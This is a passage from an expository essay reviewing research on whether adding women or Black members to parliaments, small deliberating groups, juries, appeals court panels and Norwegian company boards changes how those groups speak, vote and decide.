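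This is better evidence that the relationship bends than of why it does. Countries with many women in parliament differ from others in ways that also affect budgets, and, as described earlier, quotas that raised women's share in Spain and Italy didn't change the mix of local spending. Khan cites a similar comparison of Romanian politicians in the European Parliament and the national parliament. Women spoke up for women more than men did in the European Parliament, but the difference was less clear in the national one. The study attributed this to a lack of critical mass in the national parliament, but the two institutions also differ in many other ways.

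### A tipping point in a naming game

The clearest evidence of a tipping point comes from an experiment outside politics. In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) recruited 194 people and divided them into ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, members met in random pairs, saw a picture of a face and typed a name for it. They earned money if the two names matched and lost money otherwise. Every group soon settled on one name. The researchers then brought in confederates who kept using a different one.

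In the five groups where confederates made up 21% or less of the group, the old name survived, and on average only 6% of the other players were using the new one at the end. In the five groups where they made up 25 to 31%, at least 72% of the others adopted it. In one pair of groups, a single extra confederate changed the outcome.

Such a sharp change can come from the way people learn. Suppose players use whichever name they have met more often in their last 12 rounds. If 15% of partners are confederates and everyone else uses the old name, the chance that a player has met the new name more than six times, and so switches, is about 1 in 1,500. At 25%, it is about 1 in 70. Each player who switches makes the new name more common, so others become more likely to switch too. In the researchers' own model, the tipping point depends on how much people remember, and they stress that 25% is not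 a universal figure.

Players in a naming game want to agree and don't care which name they settle on, but a legislator who opposes a child-care bill gains nothing by agreeing with its supporters. A majority of 75 can keep outvoting a minority of 25 indefinitely. The players also couldn't see how large the minority was, whereas male legislators can see women's numbers growing and organise against them.

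The confederates also all wanted the same thing and never gave in, whereas women legislators belong to rival parties and compromise like anyone else. If only one woman in five were as committed as a confederate, committed members would make up less than a quarter of even an all-female chamber.

The experiment applies better to an institution's habits, such as meeting hours or style of debate, where members often benefit from doing what others do. Dahlerup thought this was the one area where change might come almost automatically as a minority grew. Researchers studying American city council minutes found a related effect by comparing close elections between women and men. Replacing a man with a woman raised women's share of seats by 20 percentage points but their participation by 25, because women with at least one female colleague took part more than women who sat alone. The researchers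 detected no effect on voting patterns or policy.

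## Who speaks in small groups, and how the voting rule changes it

Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Shaker (2012), in *Gender Inequality in Deliberative Participation*, ran an experiment to test whether the number of women in a group and the group's voting rule affect how much women speak. They recruited 470 students and local residents in two American towns and formed 94 groups of five. They randomly varied the number of women in each group, from none to five, and rolled dice to choose whether the group would decide by majority or unanimous vote.

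Each group had to agree on the fairest way to share money that its members would earn later, in a task they knew nothing about. They could let everyone keep their own earnings, divide the total equally or guarantee everyone a minimum income. They also had to imagine applying their choice to society as a whole. The groups talked for 25 minutes on average and then voted by secret ballot. The researchers recorded each person on a separate audio track, which let them measure exactly how long everyone spoke.

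### Speaking time

In a five-person group, an equal share of the conversation is 20%. The table shows the share taken by the average man and the average woman in the mixed groups.

| Women in the group | Majority rule: each man | Majority rule: each woman | Unanimity: each man | Unanimity: each woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.8% | 13.0% | 20.5% | 17.9% |
| 2 | 22.2% | 16.6% | 21.6% | 17.6% |
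| 3 | 25.5% | 16.3% | 24.0% | 17.3% |
| 4 | 18.3% | 20.4% | 28.9% | 17.8% |

Under majority rule, a lone woman spoke far less than her share, but in groups of four women and one man, the women on average spoke about as much as the man. Under unanimity, a lone woman came close to an equal share, but a lone man took 29% of the conversation, more than his equal share of 20%.

Across the 64 mixed groups, each additional woman reduced the average man's lead over the average woman by about 4 percentage points under majority rule and increased it by about 3 points under unanimity. The two effects differ by 6.9 points, with a standard error of 2.8, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

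The middle rows of the table fit this pattern less well. In groups with two women, men's lead differed little between majority rule (5.6 points) and unanimity (4.0). In groups with three women, men's lead was larger under majority rule, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. They suggest that women may need a large majority to overcome their disadvantage, or that this result is noise. The evidence that the voting rule matters comes mostly from groups with only one woman or one man.

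### What a veto explains

The number of votes needed to decide explains part of the pattern. In a group of five, three votes are a majority. If two women want a generous minimum income and three men don't, the men can decide without them and have little practical reason to hear them out. Under unanimity the men need both women's votes, so each woman has a veto. Unanimity also protects a man who is alone in a group with four women, because they have to persuade him instead of outvoting him.

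But under unanimity a lone woman has the same veto as a lone man, and the lone man still spoke for much longer. Three women can outvote two men under majority rule, yet each of the women spoke less than each of the men. Participants also didn't know what would happen if their group failed to agree, so it was unclear what anyone would gain by threatening to block a decision.

Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Shaker therefore put more weight on the expectations a rule creates. In their view, unanimity signals that everyone should have a say, while majority rule signals that a group may leave some people out. After they adjusted for location and one unusual group, unanimity raised a lone woman's share of the conversation by about 8 points and a lone man's by about 11, though the gap between those two increases is not statistically significant. The increase took the woman from well below an equal share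 up to one, and the man from close to an equal share to well above it.

The researchers suggest a possible explanation, which is that women in a minority take a unanimity rule as an invitation to contribute without dominating, while men take it as a reason to say as much as they can.

It also seems unlikely that women kept quiet because somebody else had already made their point. The results barely changed when the researchers accounted for whether a person's view was already the most common one in the group, and women talked longest in all-female groups, where we might expect them to agree most.

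### What the groups discussed and decided

Speaking time matters more if women and men raise different subjects. American women are more likely than men to name issues affecting children, families, the poor and the needy as important national problems. Mendelberg, Karpowitz and Goedert searched the transcripts for words about these "care" issues, as they call them (*Does Descriptive Representation Facilitate Women's Distinctive Voice?*). The table combines the results with members' private votes, taken after the discussion, on who had been most influential.

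| Mixed groups | Women outnumbered, majority rule | Women outnumbered, unanimity | More women than men, majority rule | More women than men, unanimity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of groups | 16 | 16 | 15 | 17 |
| A woman came top in the influence vote (ties included) | 13% | 25% | 73% | 53% |
| A woman was first to raise a care issue | 6% | 31% | 53% | 47% |
| Care words per 1,000 words women spoke | 6.3 | 11 | 15 | 11 |

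If sex made no difference to influence, a woman would rank as the most influential member in about 28% of the groups where women were outnumbered and about 70% of those where they were the majority. Women fell clearly short of these shares when they were outnumbered under majority rule and when they outnumbered men under unanimity. No lone woman ranked as most influential under majority rule.

Some of these differences are less solid than the percentages suggest, because they involve only a few groups. When women were outnumbered, the number of groups in which a woman came top rose from 2 to 4 under unanimity, and the number in which a woman was the first to raise a care issue rose from 1 to 5.

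Men's choice of subject changed as well. Under majority rule, 19% of men in groups with one woman mentioned children, compared with 62% in groups with four women. But the four-woman groups had only eight men in total, so the 62% represents five men.

Under majority rule, groups with more women than men set the guaranteed minimum income $3,580 higher than groups with more men than women. Under unanimity, there was no clear difference. The researchers tested only for a difference in the direction they predicted (a one-sided test), and the $3,580 difference might not pass the usual two-sided test. All-female groups set the highest minimums, averaging well above $30,000 under either rule.

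It is less clear that talking about care issues led to the higher minimum. In majority-rule groups where women were outnumbered, the more women talked about care issues relative to taxes and salaries, the lower the minimum the group chose. The researchers conclude that raising these issues backfires when women have little standing. But they did not assign topics, so women may have brought up poverty most when the men around them already opposed a generous minimum.

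### Interruptions

Other members can make it easier or harder for someone to keep talking. Mendelberg, Karpowitz and Oliphant, in *Gender Inequality in Deliberation*, classified interruptions in the same recordings as positive, such as agreeing with the speaker or finishing their thought, or negative, such as objecting or changing the subject. Under majority rule, about 70% of men's interruptions of women were negative in groups with the fewest women, and less than 20% in those with the most. Under unanimity, the number of women made no difference. Neither the rule nor the number of women changed how others interrupted men.

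In one majority-rule group with two women, a man said he talked too much and told one of the women to go ahead, then repeatedly cut her off over the next 25 seconds.

Women who received a higher proportion of negative interruptions got fewer votes for influence, even after adjusting for how often they spoke. The interruptions may have lowered their standing, but people may also have interrupted women whose arguments they already found weak. The classification of interruptions was also somewhat unreliable. Two coders agreed 79% of the time on whether an interruption was negative, and some of that agreement would have occurred by chance.

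Karpowitz and Mendelberg's book *The Silent Sex* is also based on this experiment. The findings on speaking time, influence, subjects, income and interruptions all come from the same 94 groups, so they don't independently confirm one another. Each combination of rule and number of women had only 6 to 10 groups, so one very talkative man could noticeably change an average. All the participants were white and non-Hispanic, because studying race as well would have required many more groups. But the main results were similar in both places, although one was liberal and secular and the other conservative and religious.

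### Student teams over four months

Strangers who meet once judge each other mostly by first impressions. In *Strength in Numbers?*, Karpowitz, O’Connell and colleagues (2023) instead studied American university students who worked in the same teams for four months. Their first experiment had 75 teams of accounting students, nearly all with five members, and each team had either one woman or three. The second had 145 teams on a general course, nearly all with six members, and each team had either two women or four.

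The teams ranked objects by how useful they would be for survival on the Moon. Each member then privately named the most influential person and voted for a spokesperson, who could win the team a $50 prize. The researchers divided women's share of the votes by their share of the team, so a score of 1 means women got votes in proportion to their numbers. The influence score was 0.35 lower in majority-male teams than in majority-female teams (standard error 0.085).

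In the second experiment, only 7% of women in teams with four men received the most influence votes, compared with 29% of men in teams with four women. For spokesperson, the figures were 9% and 37%. Being outnumbered therefore can't fully explain women's low standing.

Because a person's reputation for influence may differ from their effect on the decision, the researchers checked whose original ranking of the objects was closest to the team's final ranking. In teams with two women and four men, a woman came closest 39% of the time and a man 80% of the time, with ties counting for both. The researchers treat this as evidence that outnumbered women had less influence. But these teams had twice as many men as women, so a man would come closest about twice as often even if everyone had equal influence. In teams with four women and two men, the figures were 64% for women and 56% for men, so on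 this measure women had less influence per person than men when women were the majority.

This resembles what happened under unanimity in the earlier experiment, perhaps because the students had to agree on one ranking. The student experiments support the finding that being outnumbered lowers women's perceived influence, but they did not vary the voting rule, so they don't test whether unanimity can prevent this.

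Women's standing improved over time in only some of the results. In accounting students' general ratings of their teammates, lone women scored 0.38 for influence in the first month, compared with 0.82 for women in teams with three women. By the fourth month the gap had disappeared. But lone women did no better in a second survival exercise at the end of term, and in the other experiment women's ratings did not improve over the first two months.

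Halfway through the second experiment, the researchers picked a leader for each team at random. The leader's duties were mostly administrative, such as making sure the team submitted its work. In teams with more men, women received about as many influence votes as their numbers would predict when the leader was a woman, but their share did not change when the leader was a man. Fewer than half of the influence votes for women went to the leader herself, so her appointment seems to have helped other women too. The effect on the monthly ratings had weakened by the end of term.

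### Village assemblies in south India

In India's village assemblies, called gram sabhas, villagers question officials and ask for services that only the government can provide, whereas a group sharing its own earnings can carry out its own decisions. *Deliberative Democracy in an Unequal World* (Parthasarathy, Rao and Palaniswamy, 2019) uses language-processing software to analyse transcripts of these meetings in south India. It finds that villagers did challenge officials and tell them what the village needed, but that women were less likely than men to speak, set the agenda or get a relevant answer from officials.

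Parthasarathy and colleagues found that reserving the village presidency for a woman made women more likely to be heard but had little effect on whether they spoke. A woman president might therefore help other women even if no more of them speak.

The same researchers, Parthasarathy, Rao and Palaniswamy, found almost the reverse in *Unheard Voices*. They compared assemblies in villages covered by the Pudhu Vaazhvu Project, a development project in Tamil Nadu, with those in similar villages outside it. Women in the project villages were more likely to attend and speak, and they spoke for longer. But the researchers found no evidence that these women had more control over the agenda or received more relevant answers. The villages may have differed in unmeasured ways, although it isn't obvious why such differences would lead women to speak more without making officials more responsive.

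Speaking time is a better guide to influence in some settings than in others. In the five-person groups, it accounted for an estimated 59% of the combined effect of the voting rule and the number of women on the gap in perceived influence. Members of those groups made the decision themselves, so people who talked for longer had more chance to persuade the decision-makers. At a village assembly, by contrast, an official can let someone speak at length and then ignore what they said.

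Mendelberg, Karpowitz and Oliphant cite Frank Bryan's study of New England town meetings, which found that women made up a smaller share of speakers where they made up a larger share of the meeting. This is the opposite of the pattern in the five-person groups under majority rule. Towns where more women attend may differ in other ways, but the finding is a reason not to assume that results from small experimental groups apply to town meetings.

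### Moderators and speaking turns

Citizens' assemblies, which bring together members of the public to discuss policy, often divide into small groups with a moderator. The five-person groups had no moderator, only an assistant who read out the instructions and then sat apart while the members talked. A moderator who invited each person to speak in turn might have helped a lone woman as much as the unanimity rule did, and could also have stopped a lone man from taking 29% of the conversation.

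Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Shaker note that moderators usually try to bring out different opinions, and pay less attention to whether everyone gets equal time or a chance to influence the others. A moderator could call on a woman for the opposing view and still let two men fill most of the hour. Organisers could randomly assign some groups to ordinary moderation and others to fixed speaking turns, then measure who spoke and whose proposals the group adopted. The second measure matters because people can gain speaking time without getting more of a response, as happened in the Tamil Nadu project.

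## Mixed juries and appeals court panels

Juries and appeals court panels are also small groups that deliberate, but their decisions bind real people. As described earlier, chance plays a large part in who sits together, and courts record what they decide. On the US Courts of Appeals, the federal courts just below the Supreme Court, three judges usually hear each case and decide by majority. Courts record each judge's vote, so researchers can look for panel effects, which are changes in how judges decide because a colleague from a given group is sitting with them. Juries deliberate in secret and return a single verdict, so researchers can use trial records to learn whether mixed juries decide differently, but not which jurors changed their minds.

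### Conviction rates in Florida and Texas

Anwar, Bayer and Hjalmarsson (2012), in *The Impact of Jury Race in Criminal Trials*, studied more than 700 felony trials in two Florida counties from 2000 to 2010. For each trial the court called a pool of about 27 people, from whom the lawyers and judge chose a jury, usually of six. About 40% of the pools had no Black member, and most of the others had only one or two.

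| Jury pool | Black defendants convicted | White defendants convicted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Black member | 81% | 66% | +15 points |
| At least one Black member | 71% | 73% | −2 points |

When the jury pool included a Black member, juries convicted Black defendants less often, by 10 percentage points, and white defendants more often, by 7, which changed the gap between their conviction rates by 17 points.

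The researchers compared jury pools, whose makeup depends on chance, because lawyers help choose the seated juries, and comparing those could be misleading. For example, prosecutors with weak evidence might use their right to reject some candidates to remove Black ones, while prosecutors with strong evidence don't bother. Juries with a Black member would then hear stronger cases and convict more often for that reason, which would hide any effect of race. When the researchers compared seated juries instead, race appeared to matter much less.

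A Black person in the pool might affect the verdict even without serving. A prosecutor who rejects that person has one fewer rejection left to use on a white candidate who seems sympathetic to the defence. The Florida figures therefore measure the effect of a more diverse pool, which may differ from the effect of a Black juror on the jury.

The same researchers later studied Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston. *Unequal Jury Representation and Its Consequences* (Anwar, Bayer and Hjalmarsson, 2022) covers felony cases that juries decided between May 2005 and March 2012, including cases in which the jury set the sentence. It found that people from mostly white and high-income neighbourhoods were heavily over-represented on juries. When a jury had, by chance, more members from these neighbourhoods, Black defendants were more likely to be convicted and received longer sentences.

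Anwar and colleagues estimate that equal representation would halve Black defendants' median sentence and cut their chance of a life sentence by 67%. These figures are projections for a jury system the county has never had, and they are less certain than the finding that the mix of jurors matters. The study classified jurors by neighbourhood, so differences in income may explain part of the result.

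Jurors' sex seems to matter mainly for certain crimes. In *A Jury of Her Peers* (2019), Anwar, Bayer and Hjalmarsson examined more than 3,000 cases at London's Old Bailey around 1921, when women first joined its juries. The overall conviction rate hardly changed, but convictions for sex offences rose sharply. Convictions for violent crimes against women also rose relative to those for violent crimes against men.

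*The Effect of Own-Gender Jurors on Conviction Rates* (Hoekstra and Street, 2021) used chance variation in Florida jury pools and in the order in which lawyers considered candidates. When the expected share of jurors of the defendant's own sex rose by 10 percentage points, the conviction rate on drug charges fell by 18 points. The study found no effect for other charges. Ten points is less than one person on a six-member jury, so the drug estimate is surprisingly large. It may be inflated because the study tested several kinds of charge.

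### White jurors who changed before the discussion

Sommers (2006), in *On Racial Diversity and Group Decision Making*, used mock juries to study jury deliberations. Most participants were on jury duty at a Michigan courthouse. They watched a video of a trial in which a Black man was accused of sexual assault. According to *Racially Mixed Juries Deliberate More*, in Diverse: Issues In Higher Education, 14 of the 29 six-person juries were all white and 15 had four white and two Black members. Sommers used two Black jurors rather than one because a lone dissenter is especially likely to stay quiet or give in.

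The mixed juries deliberated for about 51 minutes on average, compared with 38 for the all-white ones. They discussed about 30 facts from the case instead of 26, and made about four factual errors instead of seven. White jurors cited more facts, made fewer errors and were more willing to discuss racism when they sat on a mixed jury, so Black jurors' contributions don't fully account for these differences.

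White jurors on mixed juries also judged the defendant more leniently in a private questionnaire they filled in before deliberating. They had seen who else was on the jury, but nobody had yet made an argument. This is the best evidence that a person's presence can change colleagues' decisions without any exchange of information.

It is less clear what the white jurors were doing differently. They may have studied the evidence more carefully, or they may have worried about seeming prejudiced. Sommers asked half of the juries questions about racism before the trial. These questions also made jurors more lenient, which suggests that being reminded of prejudice is enough to have an effect. But every jury saw a Black defendant, so the experiment can't show whether white jurors would have been more lenient towards a white defendant.

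The psychologist Joachim Krueger objected in The Brown Daily Herald's *Diversity leads to more thorough group decision making, study finds* (2006) that Sommers made too much of the discussions, because the juries' verdicts did not differ. But with only 14 juries in one group and 15 in the other, the experiment would probably have missed even a 30-point difference in conviction rates. Krueger's objection is a good reason not to treat a longer discussion as proof of a different outcome, though the Florida trials suggest that outcomes can change too.

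### Women on appeals court panels

In *Untangling the Causal Effects of Sex on Judging*, Boyd, Epstein and Martin (2010) looked for effects of judges' sex in 13 areas of federal appeals court law, from abortion and the death penalty to environmental protection. They found consistent effects in only one, sex discrimination at work. The table shows how often judges voted for the person alleging discrimination in these cases from 1995 to 2002, before any adjustment. The percentages are calculated from their regression results.

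| Judges | Votes for the person alleging discrimination |
|---|---|
| Men on all-male panels | 30% |
| Men sitting with at least one woman | 43% |
| Women | 44% |

Women judges were more liberal than men on average, so differences in their votes could be due to ideology rather than sex. Boyd and colleagues therefore matched women's votes with those of men who had similar ideologies and backgrounds, in cases from the same year with the same result in the lower court. After matching, women were about 10 percentage points more likely than men to support the person alleging discrimination. Men were 12 to 14 points more likely to do so when they sat with a woman than when they sat only with other men.

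The 10-point difference between women's and men's votes may understate how differently women would decide if they sat alone. Appeals judges seldom dissent, so the members of a panel usually vote alike, and the men with whom the researchers compared women include some who sat with women and were influenced by them. This could explain why a woman's presence changed men's votes by more than women and men differed from each other.

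The evidence that men changed their votes is stronger than the evidence that women voted differently from men. In the unmatched data, the difference between women's and men's votes was not statistically significant after adjusting for ideology, whereas the change in men's votes was significant in every version of the analysis. Testing 13 areas raises the risk of a false finding, but the estimated change in men's votes is about four times its standard error, and it appeared in the area where theory and earlier studies had most clearly predicted it.

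Some of the null results in other types of case are weak evidence, because the data contain only 27 votes by women in abortion cases and 16 in campaign finance cases, too few to detect anything but a very large difference. Women cast many more votes in sexual harassment cases, and Boyd and colleagues found no effect there. But Farhang and Wawro found differences between women and men in a broader set of harassment cases.

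### Black judges and affirmative action

Kastellec (2013), in *Racial Diversity and Judicial Influence on Appellate Courts*, found a larger panel effect in cases about affirmative action (programmes that favour disadvantaged groups in areas such as hiring or university admissions). The study covers 182 decisions by federal appeals panels, from 1971 to 2008, on challenges to race-based programmes. Panels with at least one Black judge upheld the programme in 90% of cases (27 of 30), compared with about 53% for panels without one.

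A Black judge's own vote can explain only part of this difference, because the other two judges on the panel can outvote them, and only 18% of the cases had any dissent. Judges who weren't Black supported the programme 53% of the time when they sat without a Black judge and 81% of the time when they sat with one. After Kastellec adjusted for ideology, party and other differences, having a Black colleague raised the probability of a vote for the programme by about 25 to 30 percentage points.

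The exact size of the effect is uncertain, because only 58 votes came from judges sitting with a Black colleague. Most of the Black judges were Democrats, so Kastellec's results mainly compare sitting with a Black Democrat to sitting with a non-Black Democrat. They provide little evidence about the effect of sitting with a Black Republican. An earlier unpublished study by Cameron and Cummings also found a panel effect in affirmative action cases, but a limited one.

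Cox and Miles found a similar effect in cases under the Voting Rights Act, the law behind the majority-minority districts described earlier. Judges who weren't Black were more likely to find that a state or locality had broken the law if one of their colleagues was Black.

### Why colleagues change their votes

There are several possible explanations for panel effects, and more than one could be true.

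| Explanation | Why a colleague votes differently | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The new member offers facts or arguments that the others lack | Colleagues change after discussion, and members with more relevant experience have more influence |
| Anticipation of dissent | Giving way avoids the trouble and scrutiny a dissent would bring | Influence is greater when a higher court is likely to agree with the dissenter |
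| Bargaining | The colleague gives way in return for something else | The new member concedes on the opinion's wording or in other cases |
| Self-monitoring | The colleague takes more care to avoid prejudice, or the appearance of it | Colleagues change before discussion, whatever the new member thinks |

Boyd and colleagues favour the information explanation. Women judges made their careers in a profession dominated by men, so they may know things about discrimination at work that their male colleagues find credible. If women simply voted as representatives of their sex, we would expect them to vote differently from men in abortion cases too, and men's votes not to change when a woman sits on the panel. But the other explanations in the table could also explain why men's votes change only in discrimination cases, since a woman may care more about those cases and men may be more self-conscious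 in them.

Differences between generations of women judges support the idea that experience matters. *Trailblazers and Those That Followed* found that women judges who graduated from law school between 1954 and 1975, when women faced severe discrimination in the profession, were more favourable than men to people alleging sex discrimination, whereas later women graduates were not. This explains why some women vote differently, but it doesn't show that they change colleagues' votes by sharing what they know. Researchers could test that by checking whether men's votes change more when they sit with a woman of the older generation than with a younger one.

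Some evidence suggests that judges anticipate dissent, but it comes from research on party. In earlier work, Kastellec found that a lone Democrat or Republican had the most influence on two colleagues from the other party when both the full appeals court and the Supreme Court leaned the lone judge's way. A dissent is more threatening if a higher court may adopt it. The same comparison for lone women and lone Black judges would show whether their influence works this way too. The small number of dissents can't settle the question, because no dissent is recorded when colleagues give way to avoid one.

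To study bargaining, researchers would need to look at more than who won. A panel may hear several cases in the same sitting, so a male judge who gives way in a discrimination case might get his colleague's vote in a tax case. He might also side with the employee, but on narrow grounds that help few other employees. Kastellec notes that research on panel effects has counted votes and not examined the legal reasoning in the opinions, so it could easily have missed such concessions.

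Sommers's questionnaire provides the clearest support for self-monitoring, since white jurors' views had changed before anyone could inform or bargain with them. Justice Antonin Scalia described a similar effect on the Supreme Court, saying that Thurgood Marshall, its first Black member, "could be a persuasive force just by sitting there". However, jurors serve together once, while judges may sit together for decades and so may have less reason to be self-conscious with a familiar colleague.

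Kastellec also tried to separate these explanations by looking at Republican judges who weren't Black, the group least inclined to uphold affirmative action.

| The Republican judge's two colleagues | Votes to uphold the programme |
|---|---|
| Two Republicans | 36% |
| One Republican and one Democrat, neither Black | About the same |
| Two Democrats, neither Black | 67% |
| One Black Democrat and one Democrat who wasn't Black | 80% |
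| One Black Democrat and one Republican | 86% |

One Black Democrat made a large difference to a Republican majority, while one Democrat who wasn't Black made almost none. Kastellec concludes that Black judges influenced Republicans through their presence or their arguments, and that Republicans were probably not just going along with a colleague's vote. The evidence is suggestive, but it doesn't rule out that Republicans were responding to the prospect of a dissent. Black judges supported these programmes more consistently than other Democrats did, so colleagues may have thought them more likely to dissent. The samples are also small, and the difference between sitting with one Black Democrat and sitting with two other Democrats narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance.

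More court records of the same kind would not separate the effect of a judge's race from the effect of the judge's position on affirmative action. Researchers would need Black judges who opposed affirmative action programmes, but only 2 of the 32 votes by Black judges went against one.

An experiment could better show why colleagues affect a judge's vote. Judges could read a mock case, learn who their colleagues were and vote privately, then discuss the case and vote again. If the first vote differed depending on who the colleagues were, that would point to self-monitoring or anticipation of dissent. A further difference after discussion would point to information or bargaining. Telling some panels that nobody could publish a dissent would help separate self-monitoring from anticipation of dissent.

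### Mostly in cases about the group itself

Most of these effects appear in cases that concern the group the new member belongs to, such as sex discrimination for women judges and affirmative action or voting rights for Black judges. The Old Bailey results fit this pattern. Appointing more women to a court might therefore have little effect on most of its decisions.

Class actions, in which one lawsuit covers many people with the same complaint, may be an exception. Burbank and Farhang found that appeals panels with one Black judge were more likely to let cases proceed as class actions, as were panels with two women, but not those with only one. Class action rules affect many areas of law, including cases unrelated to race or sex. However, party was very strongly associated with the outcome. In decisions that set precedent, all-Democratic panels allowed class actions more than twice as often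 as all-Republican ones. Black and women judges are more often Democrats, so failing to account fully for ideology could create an apparent effect of race or sex.

Mixed groups may also reason differently on other subjects without reaching different decisions. Sommers describes an experiment by Antonio and colleagues in which white students discussed child labour or the death penalty. Students whose group included a Black participant, who was working with the researchers, later wrote essays that showed more complex thinking than essays by students in all-white groups. The students had no verdict to reach, so the essays are evidence only about how people think.

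Even in cases about the group, winning votes may not bring lasting influence over the law. Appeals panels choose which of their opinions to publish as binding precedent, and unpublished opinions have less effect on later cases. *How policy influence varies with race and gender in the US courts* argues that the courts' norms leave women and people of colour with less than their share of this power. It suggests that diverse panels might publish less often because they discuss cases for longer and their members hold more varied views. If so, studies that use only published decisions, such as Kastellec's, could misjudge how mixed panels affect votes, because the unpublished cases they leave out would differ between mixed and other panels.

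Copus, Hübert and Pellaton, in *Trading Diversity?*, object that much of the research on judges' race and sex relies on few cases and judges, and uses designs that can't firmly establish cause. They collected every civil rights case filed in 20 federal trial courts over several decades. A dataset that large can give a much better estimate of how individual judges differ. But trial judges usually decide alone, so the data can't show how they influence one another.

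## Gender quotas on company boards

A company board, like an appeals panel, is a small group that decides by majority, but its members are supposed to share one aim. Directors must act in the company's interests, which shareholders usually take to mean profit. A woman on a village council can ask for a pump because women want one, but a woman on a board who wants more flexible hours for staff has to argue that they will benefit the company. We might therefore expect a quota to change a board's decisions less than a council's, and to matter most where it is unclear which choice is more profitable.

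### Norway's law

In December 2003 Norway became the first country to pass a quota for company boards, requiring at least 40% of each sex among the directors whom shareholders elect. According to Eckbo, Nygaard and Thorburn (2022), in *Valuation Effects of Norway's Board Gender-Quota Law Revisited*, the law covered public limited companies, including all Norwegian companies on the Oslo stock exchange, but not the far more numerous private limited companies. It would have lapsed if enough companies had complied voluntarily by 2005. Too few did, so in December 2005 the government made it compulsory and gave existing companies two years to comply or face dissolution. All of them had complied by April 2008.

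The number of women required depends on the board's size. A board of five, the average size, needs two, and a board of nine needs four. Average board size did not change, so companies mostly replaced men instead of adding seats. Women's share of directors rose from about 5% in 2001 to about 40% in early 2008, well above the 30% that advocates of critical mass usually cite. The government's motive was equality, not company performance. Because poor company results did not prompt the law, its effects are easier to study.

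### Did shareholders lose money?

In *The Changing of the Boards*, Ahern and Dittmar (2012) concluded that the quota was very costly. They reported that share prices fell when the government first raised the idea, and that companies with all-male boards later lost 20% or more of their value.

Their first test concerns 22 February 2002, when the trade minister, Ansgar Gabrielsen, unexpectedly backed a quota in a newspaper interview. Over the five trading days centred on that date, shares in 94 Norwegian companies did 2.57% worse on average than shares in American companies from the same industries. Companies with no women directors did 3.5 percentage points worse than the other Norwegian companies.

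But Gabrielsen withdrew his support the next day. When Eckbo and colleagues looked at each day separately, they found no significant fall on the Friday and a fall of about 2% on the Monday, after the retraction. Taken literally, the Monday fall means investors were disappointed that a quota had become less likely. But it might be a late reaction to the interview, since about 30 of the 94 companies had no usable one-day return on any given day.

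A second correction matters more, because it removes the result whichever day is the right one. Ahern and Dittmar treated the 94 companies as independent pieces of evidence, but shares on the same exchange tend to rise and fall together. If N companies' returns have an average correlation of ρ (rho), the true standard error is larger than the one they used by a factor of

√(1 + (N − 1)ρ)

With 94 companies and a correlation of 0.1, which is typical for Oslo, the corrected standard error is 3.2 times as large. A fall that seemed to be four standard errors from zero would then be little more than one.

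Ahern and Dittmar's second test used Tobin's Q, a company's market value relative to the value of its assets. They used the number of women on each board in 2002 to predict how much the quota would force the board to change, and found that Q fell most where boards had to change most. But the effect appeared only in 2008, during the financial crisis. Larger companies had more women directors in 2002 and also came through the crisis better. Eckbo and colleagues got a similar result when they used a company's sales as the predictor instead of its share of women directors, and the effect was no longer significant once they left out five state-controlled companies.

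Using 2002 as the starting point is also a problem, because 29% of listed companies had moved closer to the quota that spring, after the government proposed it. Starting from 2001 instead shrinks the estimate by almost two-thirds.

| What the test measures | Choice | Estimate | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share prices over five days | Companies treated as independent | −2.57% | Yes |
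| Share prices on the Monday alone | Companies treated as independent | −1.99% | Yes |
| Share prices over five days | Allowing for shares that move together | −2.20% | No |
| Tobin's Q, for each 10-point rise in women's share | Starting from 2002 boards | −0.19 | Yes |
| Tobin's Q, for each 10-point rise in women's share | Starting from 2001 boards | −0.07 | No |

Eckbo and colleagues also examined four later announcements. Share prices moved significantly on only one of those days, and they rose that day. Parliament approved a large gas field the same day, and shares in foreign oil companies listed in Oslo, which the quota did not cover, also rose.

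None of this proves that the quota cost nothing. If a fall of 2.2% is not significant, its 95% interval must stretch to at least −4.4%, so the five-day test can't rule out a loss of that size. Companies' behaviour is a better reason to doubt a large loss. Almost no companies added seats for women so that they could keep their experienced men, although Eckbo and Ødegaard point out in *Den norske styrekvoteringen* (2026) that this would have cost a tiny fraction of the loss that Ahern and Dittmar estimated.

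### Who filled the seats

Ahern and Dittmar blamed the losses on inexperienced directors, and business leaders had warned that Norway had too few qualified women. *Breaking the Glass Ceiling?* (Bertrand, Black and colleagues, 2019) found that the women appointed after the reform were better qualified on paper than the women who had served before it, with almost a year more education. The share who had been in the top tenth of earners for their age and education rose from 44% to 52%, while for male directors it rose from 61% to 63%. The earnings gap between women and men on the same board narrowed from about 36% to about 25%.

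Bertrand and colleagues estimated how many other women might have been suitable by building an index from the characteristics that predicted which men became directors before the reform. In 2003 more than 5,000 Norwegian women scored at least as high as the median male director, while the companies covered by the quota had only 581 women directors in 2008. Like the earnings measure used for Swedish councillors, the index omits some abilities. It also gives higher scores to people who resemble the men companies used to choose.

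The new directors had less experience of running companies, but Eckbo and Ødegaard argue that they learned quickly. Before the quota, share prices reacted less strongly when a woman director bought shares in her own company than when a man did. After the quota, they reacted at least as strongly, apparently because investors thought the women knew as much about the company's prospects as the men. These reactions don't show how much influence the women had on the board.

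### Fewer layoffs

The best evidence that the quota changed decisions comes from *A Female Style in Corporate Leadership?* (Matsa and Miller, 2013). Matsa and Miller matched each of 104 listed Norwegian companies with similar companies from three groups that the quota did not cover: unlisted companies in Norway, listed companies elsewhere in Scandinavia, and unlisted companies elsewhere in Scandinavia.

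Three comparison groups are useful because a recession may affect listed companies differently from unlisted ones, and Norway differently from its neighbours. Suppose profits fall by 5 points at listed Norwegian companies and by 2 at unlisted ones, a difference of −3. In neighbouring countries, they fall by 1 point at listed companies and by 2 at unlisted ones, a difference of +1. The estimated effect of the quota is then −3 − 1 = −4 points.

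In their 2012 draft, Matsa and Miller estimated that annual profits fell by 4.1% of assets and labour costs rose by the same amount. Revenue and other costs hardly changed. In the full sample, companies cut their workforce by more than 1% in about a third of years, and the quota reduced the probability of such a cut by 25 percentage points. It had no clear effect on how often companies expanded. The main estimate implies that companies had 36% more employees than they would have had without the quota, but estimates that give less weight to extreme cases range from about 12% to 22%.

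The effects were larger at companies that had no women directors in 2006. Affected companies kept making acquisitions and starting joint ventures as often as others, so their boards had not stopped making big decisions.

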